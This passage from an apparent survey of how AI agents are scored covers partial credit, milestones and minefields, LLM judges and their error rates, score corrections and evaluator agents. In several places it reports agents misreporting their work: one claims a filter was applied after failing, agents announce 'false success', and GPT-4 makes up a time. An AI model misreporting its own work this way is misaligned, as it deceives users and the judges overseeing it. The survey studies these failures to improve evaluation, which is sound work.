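The agent earns half the points but no completion bonus, so its score is 0.25.

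Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested, completed 30.3 per cent of the tasks and had an average score of 39.3 per cent. Because the completion bonus makes up half the score, the average score is lower than the average share of points earned, which was 2 × 39.3 − 30.3 = 48.3 per cent. On the tasks it failed, the model earned about 26 per cent of the points on average.

Current benchmarks use the same idea for much longer tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 computer tasks, with an average of 27 checkpoints each. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The benchmark checks the final state, so the order of the work doesn't matter. The best agent in the study, built on Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6 per cent of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8 per cent. On the longest tasks, completion fell almost to zero while partial scores stayed high.

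This gap arises partly because small chances of failure compound over many checkpoints. An agent with a 95 per cent chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, independently of the others, would pass all of them only 25 per cent of the time (0.95²⁷). Real checkpoints aren't independent, but a high partial score is still weak evidence that an agent can finish a long task.

Designers also differ in how they award credit. *The Agent's First Day* (2026) scores each task by the share of checkpoints passed and averages the scores over tasks. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) follows the approach of Xu and colleagues but can also credit earlier checkpoints when the final document is correct, even if the transcript doesn't show them. This is reasonable when the checkpoint is reading an input file, since the agent could hardly have produced the document without doing so.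 But in the kettle shop, the same rule would give an agent credit for an eligibility check it never ran.

### When the weights decide the ranking

Suppose two agents attempt the kettle refund and neither finishes. Agent A does all the checks but stops before issuing the refund. Agent B looks up the order and immediately refunds it, then stops without replying to the customer.

| Checkpoint | Agent A | Agent B | Equal weights | Weights that favour the refund |
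|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify the customer | Pass | Fail | 1 | 1 |
| Look up the order | Pass | Pass | 1 | 1 |
| Check eligibility | Pass | Fail | 1 | 1 |
| Refund $40 | Fail | Pass | 1 | 5 |
| Tell the customer | Fail | Fail | 1 | 2 |
| **Score of agent A** | | | 3/5 = 0.6 | 3/10 = 0.3 |
| **Score of agent B** | | | 2/5 = 0.4 | 6/10 = 0.6 |

Agent A wins with equal weights, and agent B wins with the other weights. A completion bonus wouldn't decide between them, because neither agent would get it. A customer waiting for the money would prefer agent B, while a shop worried about fraud would prefer agent A. The tester therefore has to decide what the score is for before choosing weights.

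If all weights are positive, changing them can reverse the order of two agents on a task only if each agent passes a checkpoint that the other fails. This can't happen when each checkpoint depends on the one before, because the agent that gets further has passed everything the other has. For example, one task in *TheAgentCompany* gives 1 point for downloading a database program, 3 for building it and 2 for starting it as a server. An agent can't start a program it hasn't built, so changing these points can't reverse the order of two agents on this task, though it can still reverse the order of their average scores over several tasks.

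Grouping checks into checkpoints implicitly weights them. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, calculates three partial scores from the same checks. Suppose a task has two checkpoints, one with a single check and the other with nine. An agent that passes only the single check has completed half the checkpoints but a tenth of the checks.

*VibeLifeBench* (2026) gives safety checks the largest weights so that many routine successes don't obscure an unsafe action. But a weighted sum limits the penalty for failing a check to that check's weight. If a safety check were worth 40 of 100 points, an agent that leaked a customer's address could still score 60.

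### Milestones and minefields

Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *ToolSandbox*, let a single forbidden event cancel all credit. Their 1,032 scenarios use two kinds of event: milestones, which must happen, and minefields, which must not. In one scenario, a user wants to send a text message but the phone's mobile service is off. The milestones are:

1. The phone's settings show that mobile service is on.
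2. The agent has searched for the right contact.
3. The agent has called the messaging tool with the right arguments.
4. The message database contains the right text and number.

Milestones 1 and 2 can come in either order, but both must come before 3, and 3 must come before 4. A program measures how well each turn of the run matches each milestone, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then assigns milestones to turns in the permitted order so as to get the highest average match, M. The final score is

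score = M × (1 if the run matches no minefield, otherwise 0)

Minefields mainly appear in tasks that the agent can't complete. In one, the agent needs the current time but has no tool to find it. GPT-4 made up a time and used it in a calculation, which triggered a minefield and reduced its score to 0.

Weaker models could also outscore stronger ones on these impossible tasks. Mistral-7B averaged 29.8 points out of 100 overall but 76.8 on the impossible tasks, while GPT-4o averaged 73.0 overall and only 42.0 on them. Lu and colleagues call the weaker models' high scores a side effect, because these models often failed to call any tools and so rarely called a forbidden one. The do-nothing agent in τ-bench benefited in the same way.

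*ToolSandbox* remains in use, but some researchers convert its score back into pass or fail. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) counts any score above 0.55 as a success, so an agent can miss one of four all-or-nothing milestones and still pass. That may be acceptable for a loosely worded message, but not if the agent failed to verify a customer before a refund.

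### How far a run stays executable

Rezaeian and colleagues also use the position of each run's first invalid call to measure how far the agent got without one. A call is executable if the tool is available, its arguments are valid, its preconditions hold and any values it refers to exist. For a run of T calls, the first-error depth D is the position of the first call that isn't executable, or T + 1 if there is none. Several measures follow from D:

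- The executability curve gives, for each k, the share of all runs with D greater than k. It also falls when short runs end, so a drop doesn't always mean an error.
- The trajectory executability rate is the share of runs with no invalid call.
- The normalised area is the average of (D − 1) / T.
- The recovery rate is the share of runs with an invalid call that still succeed.

These measures can diverge widely from success. In one group of 200 runs, an agent built on Llama-4 Maverick followed an unchecked plan. Only 10 runs were fully executable, and all 10 succeeded. Another 138 runs, or 93 per cent of the successes, recovered from an invalid call.

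For the GPT-5.4 agent described earlier, checking the plan before acting doubled the share of runs without an invalid call but left the success rate unchanged. On the airline and retail tasks of τ³-bench, checking had no consistent benefit. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that a customer's replies may make the plan outdated.

Executability does not measure progress. An agent that looks up order 1042 six times and stops has a fully executable run but achieves almost nothing. Another agent might mistype the order number in its second call, correct it and finish the refund in seven calls. Its normalised area would be only 1/7, because the measure excludes everything after the first error.

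### Efficiency and evidence in research agents

Research agents search the web and write an answer, so their work may leave no database or files to inspect for progress. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, score the whole run instead. (This is a different method from the TRACE in the previous section.) The utility of a run is

U = A × Eᵃ × Cᵇ

where A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, E is efficiency, C is cognitive quality, and a and b are weights. A wrong answer therefore gets no partial credit, however good the search was.

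The efficiency score falls as the total penalty for the agent's actions rises. An action receives an extra penalty if neither it nor the previous action brought the agent closer to the correct answer, especially if the two actions led to similar observations. The program measures closeness by comparing numerical representations of the observation and the correct answer.

Cognitive quality combines the agent's recovery from misleading information with how well the cited evidence supports the answer. For the evidence score, a language model estimates the probability that each claim follows from its sources. The program then takes the geometric mean of these probabilities, so one unsupported claim can lower the score sharply. If four claims have a probability of 0.95 and the fifth has 0.01, the geometric mean is 0.38, compared with an ordinary average of 0.76.

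| Agent | Correct answers | Utility | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.2% | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 75.4% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 65.8% | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| AgentFounder-30B | 60.1% | 0.81 | 0.88 |

Ranking by utility reverses the order within each pair, but the published figures don't fit the formula. If wrong answers count as 0 and neither E nor C exceeds 1, average utility can't be higher than the share of correct answers. AgentFounder's average utility is 0.81, but its share of correct answers is only 0.601. The most likely explanation is that the averages include only runs with correct answers. In that case, multiplying each average by the share of correct answers gives about 0.49 for AgentFounder and 0.43 for DeepSeek, while the OpenAI and Gemini agents are nearly tied at 0.66.

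*TRACE* also gives credit for failed tasks in a different way, using the minimum hint rate, which is the smallest share of a reference solution that an agent must see before it succeeds at a chosen rate, such as 90 per cent. On 50 very hard tasks, AgentFounder and DeepSeek each solved only two without help, but AgentFounder needed 22 per cent of the solution on average and DeepSeek needed 35 per cent.

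### Predicting the outcome from the path

A program can also learn from past runs what a promising path looks like. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) represented the meaning of every action and observation numerically, leaving out the agent's reasoning. Their model, Precog-RM, compares a run with a few labelled successes and failures on the same task, then estimates the probability that the run will succeed.

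The measure of accuracy was AUROC, the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. The best results reached 0.95 on customer service (τ²-bench) and on function calling. On AgentClinic, where an agent interviews a simulated patient, orders tests and gives a diagnosis, the best results were only 0.78 to 0.87, depending on the model.

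To find out why AgentClinic was harder, Gill and colleagues took 200 runs from each model, went back to the point just before the diagnosis and had the model make the diagnosis ten times. For the three models in the main study, the ten diagnoses were all correct or all wrong in only 40 to 61 per cent of runs. In the rest, the same interview and tests led to both correct and wrong diagnoses, so even a predictor given each run's exact chance of success would reach an AUROC of only 0.89 to 0.95. For a fourth model, GPT-5.6-Terra, the ten diagnoses were all correct or all wrong in 95 per cent of runs, and the maximum AUROC was 0.99. The limit therefore depends on how reliably a model turns its evidence into a diagnosis, and isn't fixed for medical tasks.

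Precog-RM can also make predictions during a run. When it stopped τ²-bench runs as soon as its confidence reached 90 per cent, it ended 45 per cent of them early and predicted the outcome correctly in 84 per cent of those. Early stopping saves computing time in training, where some errors are tolerable. In one experiment, it cut computation by 47 per cent, and the trained model passed 31.9 per cent of test runs, compared with 35.0 per cent without early stopping. But because about one in six of the early predictions was wrong, they are a poor basis for a final verdict on an agent. The method also needs labelled runs of the same task, and training it on other benchmarks gave no benefit on a new one.

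A predicted chance of success doesn't measure how much work the agent has done. For example, after the four read-only steps of the refund, the agent is very likely to succeed, but the customer has received nothing.

### Lost work and slow starts

Suppose an agent has to correct four customers' addresses. It corrects three, then restores yesterday's backup, which erases its corrections. Progress measured on the current state rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0. The progress rate in *AgentBoard* stays at 0.75 because it keeps the highest value so far. The agent therefore scores higher than one that corrected a single address and stopped, although only the second agent's correction remains.

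*ToolSandbox* has a similar weakness. It can match a milestone to the turn when the milestone was true, so it may miss a later loss of that progress unless a minefield covers the loss. A check of the final state, as in *OSWorld 2.0*, would give this agent 0. Even a 0 would understate the damage if the backup also erased today's orders, which none of the subgoals mention. Reporting both the highest and the final progress would reveal the lost corrections. Detecting the lost orders requires a minefield or a comparison of the whole database.

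Progress scores can also give exploration too little credit. An agent looking for a software fault may spend nine steps ruling out causes and repair the fault on the tenth. If the only subgoal is the repair, its progress is 0 until the last step. With a limit of nine steps, it would score the same as an agent that did nothing. The efficiency formula in *TRACE* could further penalize the search, because a ruled-out cause may look nothing like the correct answer.

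*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) measures speed by the area under the progress curve if early progress matters, and otherwise by the final progress divided by the number of turns taken to reach it. Suppose two agents finish a task in four turns. One reaches 0.75 progress after the first turn and stays there until the last, while the other makes no progress until the last. The areas are 2.75 and 0.5, but both agents average 0.25 per turn.

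Chong and colleagues recommend the area for tasks such as navigation, where finding the right room early makes the rest easier. Progress per turn suits tasks such as booking a trip, where it doesn't matter whether the agent reserves the flight or the hotel first. Both measures assume that an agent can't undo completed subgoals and still give 0 to an agent that runs out of turns while exploring.

A simulated environment allows a more direct test of whether exploration was useful. The tester can save the state and the agent's history at step nine, then let the agent continue from there several times. The tester also runs the same agent from the beginning several times, with the same number of steps as the continued runs. If the continued runs succeed more often, the exploration achieved something that the subgoals did not measure.

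## Language models as judges of transcripts

A program can compare two databases or two lists of tool calls, but it can't easily tell whether the reply to the kettle's owner was accurate and clear. Testers often give such questions to a judge, a language model that reads all or part of a transcript and returns a verdict. They can apply a judge to a new task with little or no new code. Judges also make mistakes, which can change a reported success rate as much as a real difference between agents can.

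### What a judge reads and returns

The designer of a judge must choose what the judge reads, and each choice makes some faults in the kettle refund hard or impossible to detect.

| What the judge reads | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| The final reply | The agent announced a refund but never issued it |
| The list of actions | The refund tool returned an error |
| The actions and the final screen | The order page showed a different price earlier in the run |
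| All actions and observations | Nothing in principle, but the relevant line may be hard to find |

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma et al., 2026) describes two judges for web agents that use nearly opposite evidence. WebVoyager's judge reads the screenshots and the agent's final answer but not the action history. WebJudge reads the actions and a few relevant screenshots but not the final answer, which the agent may have made up. The judge in *APEX-Agents* (2026) gets the task, the agent's output, a log of what the agent changed and a single criterion to check, but not the trajectory.

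The prompt then has to ask a question. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, use a simple prompt that gives the goal, followed by the page address, action and stated reasoning for each step. The prompt ends with the last page, either as a screenshot or as an accessibility tree. The judge answers four questions:

- Did the actions achieve the goal?
- Did the agent take unnecessary actions that could have side effects?
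- How close to optimal was the run, on a four-point scale?
- Did the agent loop through actions without making progress?

The judge writes its reasoning first and then puts each answer in a labelled field, so that a program can extract it. The reasoning comes first because a language model generates text in order, so reasoning can only influence a verdict that follows it. How much reasoning helps depends on what is being judged. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 as a judge with and without extended reasoning. Extended reasoning raised its accuracy from 84.4 to 93.1 per cent on pairs of answers where only one was correct, but raised its F1 score only from 69.5 to 72.3 on transcripts of web agents.

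A judge can return a rating or a probability instead of pass or fail, which lets the tester choose the threshold for a pass. If it returns both separate scores and an overall verdict, the verdict may not match the scores. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) found that many widely used judges don't follow the scoring scheme in their instructions. Testers can avoid this mismatch by using a program to calculate the verdict from the separate scores.

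### Writing a rubric

A rubric splits the question into criteria. Rosset and colleagues give each criterion a maximum number of points and divide the points earned by the points available, leaving out criteria that turn out not to apply. A rubric for the refund might look like this:

| Criterion | Points earned |
|---|---|
| Verifies the customer before the refund | 3 of 3 |
| Checks eligibility before the refund | 0 of 3 |
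| Refunds $40 to the original card | 3 of 3 |
| If the card has expired, offers store credit | Doesn't apply |
| Tells the customer about the refund | 1 of 1 |

Language models write many of the rubrics used to score agents' runs, and Rosset and colleagues found recurring faults in them. Some included requirements that nobody had stated, such as an apology for a broken kettle. Others counted one mistake several times, so an agent that opened the wrong order would lose points for the product, the price and the delivery date. A model that wrote the rubric and scored the run in the same call also tended to fit the criteria to what the agent had done. Their system, the Universal Verifier, therefore writes the rubric before it sees the run. It then scores the run against the rubric with and without the screenshots to expose claims that the screen doesn't support. A separate pass looks for side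 effects, since no rubric can list every unrequested action in advance.

Judges do well on narrow factual questions. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) had a judge classify how an agent responded to a request, for example by carrying it out or refusing. On 50 cases labelled by two people, the judge was right on 92 to 98 per cent, depending on the question. In *APEX-Agents*, the judge was 98.5 per cent accurate on single criteria.

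### Shortening a long transcript

A long run may be too large to send to a judge model in one request. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) asks a judge which subgoals each step of a run was aimed at and whether the step made progress. A request can include hundreds of screenshots, or about 500 megabytes, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could handle requests that large.

Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*, present LiteTrajEval, which shortens the transcript so that one call to a judge is enough:

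1. In advance, a language model reads groups of similar step outputs from old runs and writes rules for recognising warnings and errors.
2. For each new run, a program uses these rules to mark every step "ok", "warning" or "error".
3. The program compresses bulky tool results and replaces repeated text with a reference to the earlier copy.
4. If the transcript is still longer than 50,000 characters, the program shortens the longest "ok" results first, then warnings, then errors. Within a result, it keeps passages that are relevant to the task and don't repeat each other.
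5. The judge returns a report in JSON, a text format that programs can read. It contains rubric scores, the steps where the run went wrong, the type of failure and its likely cause.

The program keeps the steps in order but may cut much of their content. The longest run in the tests had 360,899 characters, so the program had to remove at least 86 per cent of them. In the refund example, the shop's rules would be a long "ok" result. If the program kept the passage on refunds but cut a general rule about verifying customers, the judge couldn't identify skipped verification as a fault.

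The alternative is to judge a run step by step or in sections, usually with several calls. Phan and colleagues compared LiteTrajEval with one such method, AgentRx, on 44 failed runs from Magentic-One, a system of cooperating agents, and 29 failed retail runs from τ-bench. Both methods used GPT-5-mini. For runs in which a method reported any failure, "Located" is the share of human-marked failures that the method placed within three steps.

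| Method | Magentic-One: reported a failure | Located | Retail: reported a failure | Located | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning and error rules alone | 57% | 48% | 31% | 55% | – |
| AgentRx | 98% | 45% | 86% | 59% | $2.46 |
| LiteTrajEval | 98% | 83% | 90% | 82% | $0.42 |

LiteTrajEval was also more than eight times as fast. But every run in the test had failed, so the test couldn't measure false alarms, and "located" doesn't penalize extra guesses. In one retail run, a customer wanted to cancel only a garden hose, and the agent cancelled the whole order at step 33. LiteTrajEval flagged steps 31, 33 and 35, while AgentRx flagged only step 11, where the agent had broken a different rule. Part of the difference may be because flagging more steps gives a method more chances to match. LiteTrajEval also missed several retail failures that began with the customer, such as wrong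 information or a missing confirmation.

A judge that scores each step separately can miss faults that only appear across several steps, such as the three $40 refunds that together exceeded the shop's $100 limit.

There is a trade-off between the number of screenshots a judge sees and their sharpness. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 931 phone runs that people had labelled. A GPT-5-mini judge was right on 83.8 per cent of them when it saw only the last screenshot. With the total number of pixels held constant, it was right on 90.3 per cent with 12 screenshots, 90.8 per cent with 48, and 86.7 per cent with 192 tiny ones. The Universal Verifier instead selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion.

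### AgentRewardBench

Lù and colleagues built AgentRewardBench to measure how well judges agree with experts. They collected 1,302 trajectories from agents built on four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-VL) attempting 351 tasks from five web benchmarks, including WebArena. One of six experts labelled each trajectory for success, side effects and repetition. A second expert also labelled a subset, and the two agreed on success in 89.3 per cent of those runs.

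The researchers then tested the benchmarks' official rules and 12 judges, all built on models from 2025 or earlier. Precision is the share of accepted runs that were good, and recall is the share of good runs that the evaluator accepted.

| Evaluator | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Official rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o with accessibility tree | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% |
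| Qwen2.5-VL with accessibility tree | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| NNetNav (Llama 3.3, reads summaries of page changes) | 52.5% | 82.4% |

No judge reached 70 per cent precision, so more than 30 per cent of the runs each one accepted were failures. The official rules passed fewer failed runs but rejected 44 per cent of the successful ones. On a task that asked for the national park closest to Maine's largest city, the rule required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected an agent that gave the name in a full sentence. The rules also ranked agents wrongly. On WebArena, they gave Qwen2.5-VL a higher success rate than GPT-4o (29.5 against 25.6 per cent), while the experts rated GPT-4o higher (42.3 against 33.3 per cent).

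*OpenComputer* (2026) compared its own programmed checks with a language model judge on 120 computer tasks. The checks agreed with people on 113 tasks, and the judge agreed with people on 95. A program can read the contents of each spreadsheet cell, while a judge working from a screenshot may miss that an agent typed two values into one cell.

Judges wrongly passed many runs because they accepted the agent's account of what it had done. One agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then wrote in its reasoning that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run. Another agent had to buy a box of cereal but only added it to the cart, and the judge described this as a purchase. Showing a GPT-4o mini judge the final page raised its precision only slightly, from 60.7 per cent to 61.5 per cent with the accessibility tree, 64.5 per cent with the screenshot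 and 62.1 per cent with both.

Judges were much worse at identifying side effects. The GPT-4o judge with the accessibility tree found 91.7 per cent of them, but only 7.7 per cent of the runs it flagged had one. The published figures imply that 72 of the 1,106 test runs, or 6.5 per cent, had a side effect and that this judge flagged more than three quarters of all runs. Flagging runs at random would have given a precision of 6.5 per cent, so the judge's warnings were little better than chance. The highest precision of any judge on side effects was 14.1 per cent. The same GPT-4o judge did far better on repetition, with a precision of 80.4 per cent and a recall of 96.9 per cent.

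The experts' labels are open to dispute too. Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 runs that the experts had marked as successful and judged 8 of them to be failures under their own guidelines, which are strict about unrequested actions and false claims.

### What judge errors do to a success rate

Suppose an agent makes N runs. G of them are good, the judge accepts A, and B are both good and accepted. By definition,

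recall = B / G and precision = B / A

so B = G × recall = A × precision. Solving for A and dividing by N gives

measured success = true success × recall / precision

The success rate a judge reports equals the true rate multiplied by the ratio of the judge's recall to its precision. In AgentRewardBench, this ratio is 0.559/0.838, or about 0.67, for the official rules and 0.831/0.698, or about 1.19, for the GPT-4o judge. The published figures imply a true success rate of 26.7 per cent across the test runs, so the rules would report 17.8 per cent and the GPT-4o judge 31.7 per cent. If precision and recall are equal, false passes and false fails cancel out, and the reported rate is correct however many errors the judge makes.

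A tester can't simply divide every score from this judge by 1.19, because precision depends on how many of the runs are good. It is safer to work with the share of good runs that the judge accepts (83 per cent) and the share of bad runs that it accepts (13 per cent):

measured success = 0.83 × true success + 0.13 × (1 − true success)

| True success | Measured success |
|---|---|
| 5% | 17% |
| 27% | 32% |
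| 60% | 55% |
| 90% | 76% |

The same judge scores weak agents too high and strong agents too low, so a 10-point difference between two agents shrinks to 7 points.

In the data from AgentRewardBench, the judge did not treat all agents alike. On WebArena, it put the success rate of Llama 3.3 at 27.6 per cent instead of 22.4, and that of Qwen2.5-VL at 52.6 per cent instead of 33.3. If its error rates had been the same for both agents, Llama 3.3, the weaker one, would have gained more. Each agent had fewer than 80 runs on WebArena, so chance may explain part of the difference.

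### Judges built on newer models

Subramanian tested four newer judges on 292 runs from AgentRewardBench. The last column applies the formula above.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Measured / true success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 88.9% | 34.8% | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.6 without extended reasoning | 77.3% | 63.0% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.6 with extended reasoning | 81.1% | 65.2% | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with extended reasoning | 89.3% | 54.3% | 0.61 |

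Unlike the 2025 judges, which overstated success, these judges understate it. The two studies used different prompts and samples, so the difference may not be due to the models alone. The low recall also depends on the threshold, because a run passed only if the judge gave it a probability of at least 0.5. Opus 5.5 had an AUROC of 0.933, so it usually ranked good runs above bad ones. A lower threshold would pass more good runs but also some bad ones. *SeekJudge* (2026), a small model trained as a judge, has a similar AUROC of 0.935 on AgentRewardBench.

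Side effects remain difficult to judge. These four judges had F1 scores of 26.7 to 34.0 on them, compared with 21.4 for the best judge in the 2025 study.

Longer runs are also hard to judge. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) uses computer tasks that people recorded in pairs with slightly different instructions. Swapping the instructions within a pair turns a competent recording into a subtle failure, such as a logo with a pentagon where the user wanted a triangle. The median task takes 121 steps. On the harder tasks, Qwen 3.6 27B did best among judges that read the whole transcript in one request, with 77.6 per cent balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on good and bad runs, so guessing gives 50 per cent). GPT-5.5 reached 80.9 per cent when it could open files and choose which screenshots to view. Near-misses like these are harder to spot than a crash or a loop,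 so judges may do better on ordinary agent failures.

Models also differ in whether they more often fail successful runs or pass failed ones. Wang and colleagues ran five judging methods with two models and examined the phone runs that at least four of the methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of these 48 runs were false fails, often because the judge relied on the last screenshot and missed that the agent had completed the task earlier. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of 78 were false passes, often in runs where the agent had ignored a condition such as "nearest". Across all the judges in the study, an agent's ranking shifted by up to 13 places depending on the judge.

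### Length, order and related models

In October 2026, Google published guidance warning that LLM judges may favour longer answers, change their verdict when the options are reordered, and overrate the output of related models, according to Lagonsin (2026) in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*.

Recent tests confirm that judges favour more elaborate answers and that the order of the answers affects their verdicts. In Subramanian's study, Claude Haiku 5.5 picked the correct one of two answers 85.7 per cent of the time when it was the more elaborate one, but only 70.7 per cent when the wrong answer was more elaborate. When the same two answers appeared in the opposite order, it changed 29.3 per cent of its verdicts. A tester can detect order bias by running every comparison in both orders. This bias can't affect a judge that reads one transcript at a time.

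Evidence that judges prefer related models is weaker in agent evaluation. Wang and colleagues tested whether judges passed failed runs more often when the agent came from their own model family. The GPT judge showed no clear difference, and the Qwen judge's false-pass rate was 8.8 points lower for its own family. The test covered only two families. In *APEX-Agents*, Gemini 3 Flash is both the judge and one of the models being evaluated, and the benchmark hides the trajectories from the judge partly to reduce the risk of self-preference.

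### What better rubrics achieve

Plain agreement with people can be misleading. If 90 of 100 runs failed, a judge that rejects everything agrees with the human labels 90 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The κ statistic corrects agreement for chance. It is 0 for a judge that rejects everything and 1 for perfect agreement. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and concluded that agreement not corrected for chance systematically overstates how well judges tell good from bad.

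Rosset and colleagues compared their Universal Verifier with WebVoyager's judge and WebJudge on 140 labelled web runs. They also upgraded the two older judges to the Universal Verifier's model, GPT-5.2.

| Judge | Model | Bad runs accepted | Good runs rejected | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 |
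| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.33 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 |

Upgrading the model behind the older judges removed most of their false passes but made them reject many more good runs. The Universal Verifier's design did better on both measures. Its developers had tuned it on these 140 runs, so a second set of 106 runs labelled by outside annotators is a fairer test. On that set, it accepted 8 per cent of bad runs and rejected 31 per cent of good ones. Its κ was 0.58, about the same as between two human annotators.

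It is still a strict judge. On the first set, its recall was 0.68 and its precision almost 1, so its estimate of the success rate would be only about 68 per cent of the true rate. The ratio for the official rules in AgentRewardBench is nearly the same.

### Using several judges

If three judges are each right 80 per cent of the time and make independent errors, a majority vote is right about 90 per cent of the time. If they all make the same errors, the vote is still right only 80 per cent of the time.

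Changing the number of votes needed to pass a run lets a tester get fewer false passes but more false fails, or the reverse. Wang and colleagues combined six judging methods that all used GPT-5-mini. Accepting a run when at least three methods voted for it gave a precision of 90.0 per cent and a recall of 93.3 per cent. Requiring five votes raised precision to 95.1 per cent but lowered recall to 67.4 per cent.

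Judges from the same company may add little independent evidence. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) asked four judges to name the step where the agent made its mistake in each of 57 runs, or to answer that there was none. Of these runs, 47 had failed. All four judges named the same step in only three runs, while the two built on GPT-6 models agreed with each other far more often. The paper concludes that the four judges represent only two sets of biases, one that places mistakes early and one that places them late or finds none.

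Judges that give different scores may still rank agents in much the same way. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), a Qwen and a Gemini judge scored 2,070 runs. One gave higher scores than the other, but their rankings of agent configurations by average score were almost identical on one of the main measures.

### Correcting a score with human labels

If people label a sample of runs, the tester can estimate how often the judge accepts good runs (q₁) and rejects bad ones (q₀). Solving the earlier equation for true success gives the correction that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

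true success = (measured success + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The GPT-4o judge correctly labels 83 per cent of positive cases (q₁ = 0.83) and 87 per cent of negative cases (q₀ = 0.87). Correcting for its errors changes a measured rate of 60 per cent to (0.60 − 0.13) / 0.70, or 67 per cent, and a measured rate of 20 per cent to 10 per cent.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction works badly for weak judges. If q₀ + q₁ − 1 is 0.1, a one-point error in the measured rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate. The correction also requires q₀ and q₁ to be the same for the new agent as for the labelled runs.

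A second method, prediction-powered inference, avoids that requirement by using human labels for the agent under test. In its simplest form, people label a random sample of the agent's runs, and the tester subtracts the judge's pass rate on that sample from the human pass rate and adds the difference to the judge's overall pass rate. Suppose a judge passes 60 per cent of 1,000 runs. On a random sample of 100, it passes 58 and people pass 52. The corrected rate is 60 − 6 = 54 per cent. The drawback is that every new agent needs its own labels.

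A few labels can reduce error more than many extra judges. AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, used five labelled datasets to correct its judges. Its *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* reports that this cut the largest error in a model's estimated quality to 1.2 per cent, half that of the best ensemble of 14 models.

These corrections apply only to the overall rate and don't identify which verdicts were wrong, so a developer who trains an agent on the runs a judge accepted will still train it on the false passes.

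## Evaluator agents that inspect the environment

A judge can't find a fact that is missing from the transcript, however good its prompt. Suppose the shop's refund tool takes only an order number and calculates the amount itself. For a kettle, it records a refund of $4 instead of $40 in the shop's database but returns only "Refund issued". The agent tells the customer that it has refunded the kettle, and a judge that reads both messages will probably pass the run.

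An evaluator agent is a judge that can act before giving its verdict, for example by opening files or querying a database. Here, one query would reveal the $4. An outcome check could run the same query, but only if someone had written it for this task beforehand. An evaluator agent chooses its own queries and can follow up on what it finds, such as by checking whether a second payment covered the missing $36.

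*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses the term "false success" for cases in which an agent claims to have finished a task but the state of the environment shows that it has not. Rates of false success ranged from 13 to 89 per cent depending on the model. Judges that read the trajectory often missed these cases, even with a checklist or an explicit instruction to verify changes. In τ²-bench, the rate was 3 per cent where an independent process could check the agent's actions, compared with 44 to 52 per cent elsewhere.

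### Agent-as-a-Judge

Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-as-a-Judge*, gave the first full account of an evaluator agent and tested it on programming agents. They wrote DevAI for this purpose, a set of 55 tasks in which an agent builds a small AI application. The tasks have 365 requirements in total, some of which depend on others. In one task, the agent must write a script that hides text in images, save the images at 1080p in a certain folder, and make control images containing the word "FUTURE". A transcript may show that the agent ran the script, but an evaluator has to open the folder to see what the images contain.

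The evaluator agent began with eight modules. Zhuge and colleagues kept the five that worked best together.

| Module | What it does | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Graph | Maps the project's files and how they depend on each other | Yes |
| Locate | Finds the file or folder that a requirement refers to | Yes |
| Read | Opens files in 33 formats, including images and video | Yes |
| Retrieve | Picks out relevant parts of long texts, such as the trajectory | Yes |
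| Ask | Decides whether the agent met the requirement | Yes |
| Search | Finds relevant pieces of code | No |
| Memory | Stores earlier verdicts | No |
| Planning | Chooses what to do next | No |

The memory module did harm because one wrong verdict could lead to others. The planning module was unstable, and the projects were too small for code search to help. The final version has no planning module, so it is less autonomous than the word "agent" suggests.

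Three programming systems, all using GPT-4o, attempted every task. Three experts then marked each requirement separately. Each pair disagreed on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of the requirements, so the experts debated until they reached a consensus. The table shows how often each evaluator agreed with that consensus.

| Evaluator | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, without the trajectory | 84.2% | 65.3% | 60.4% |
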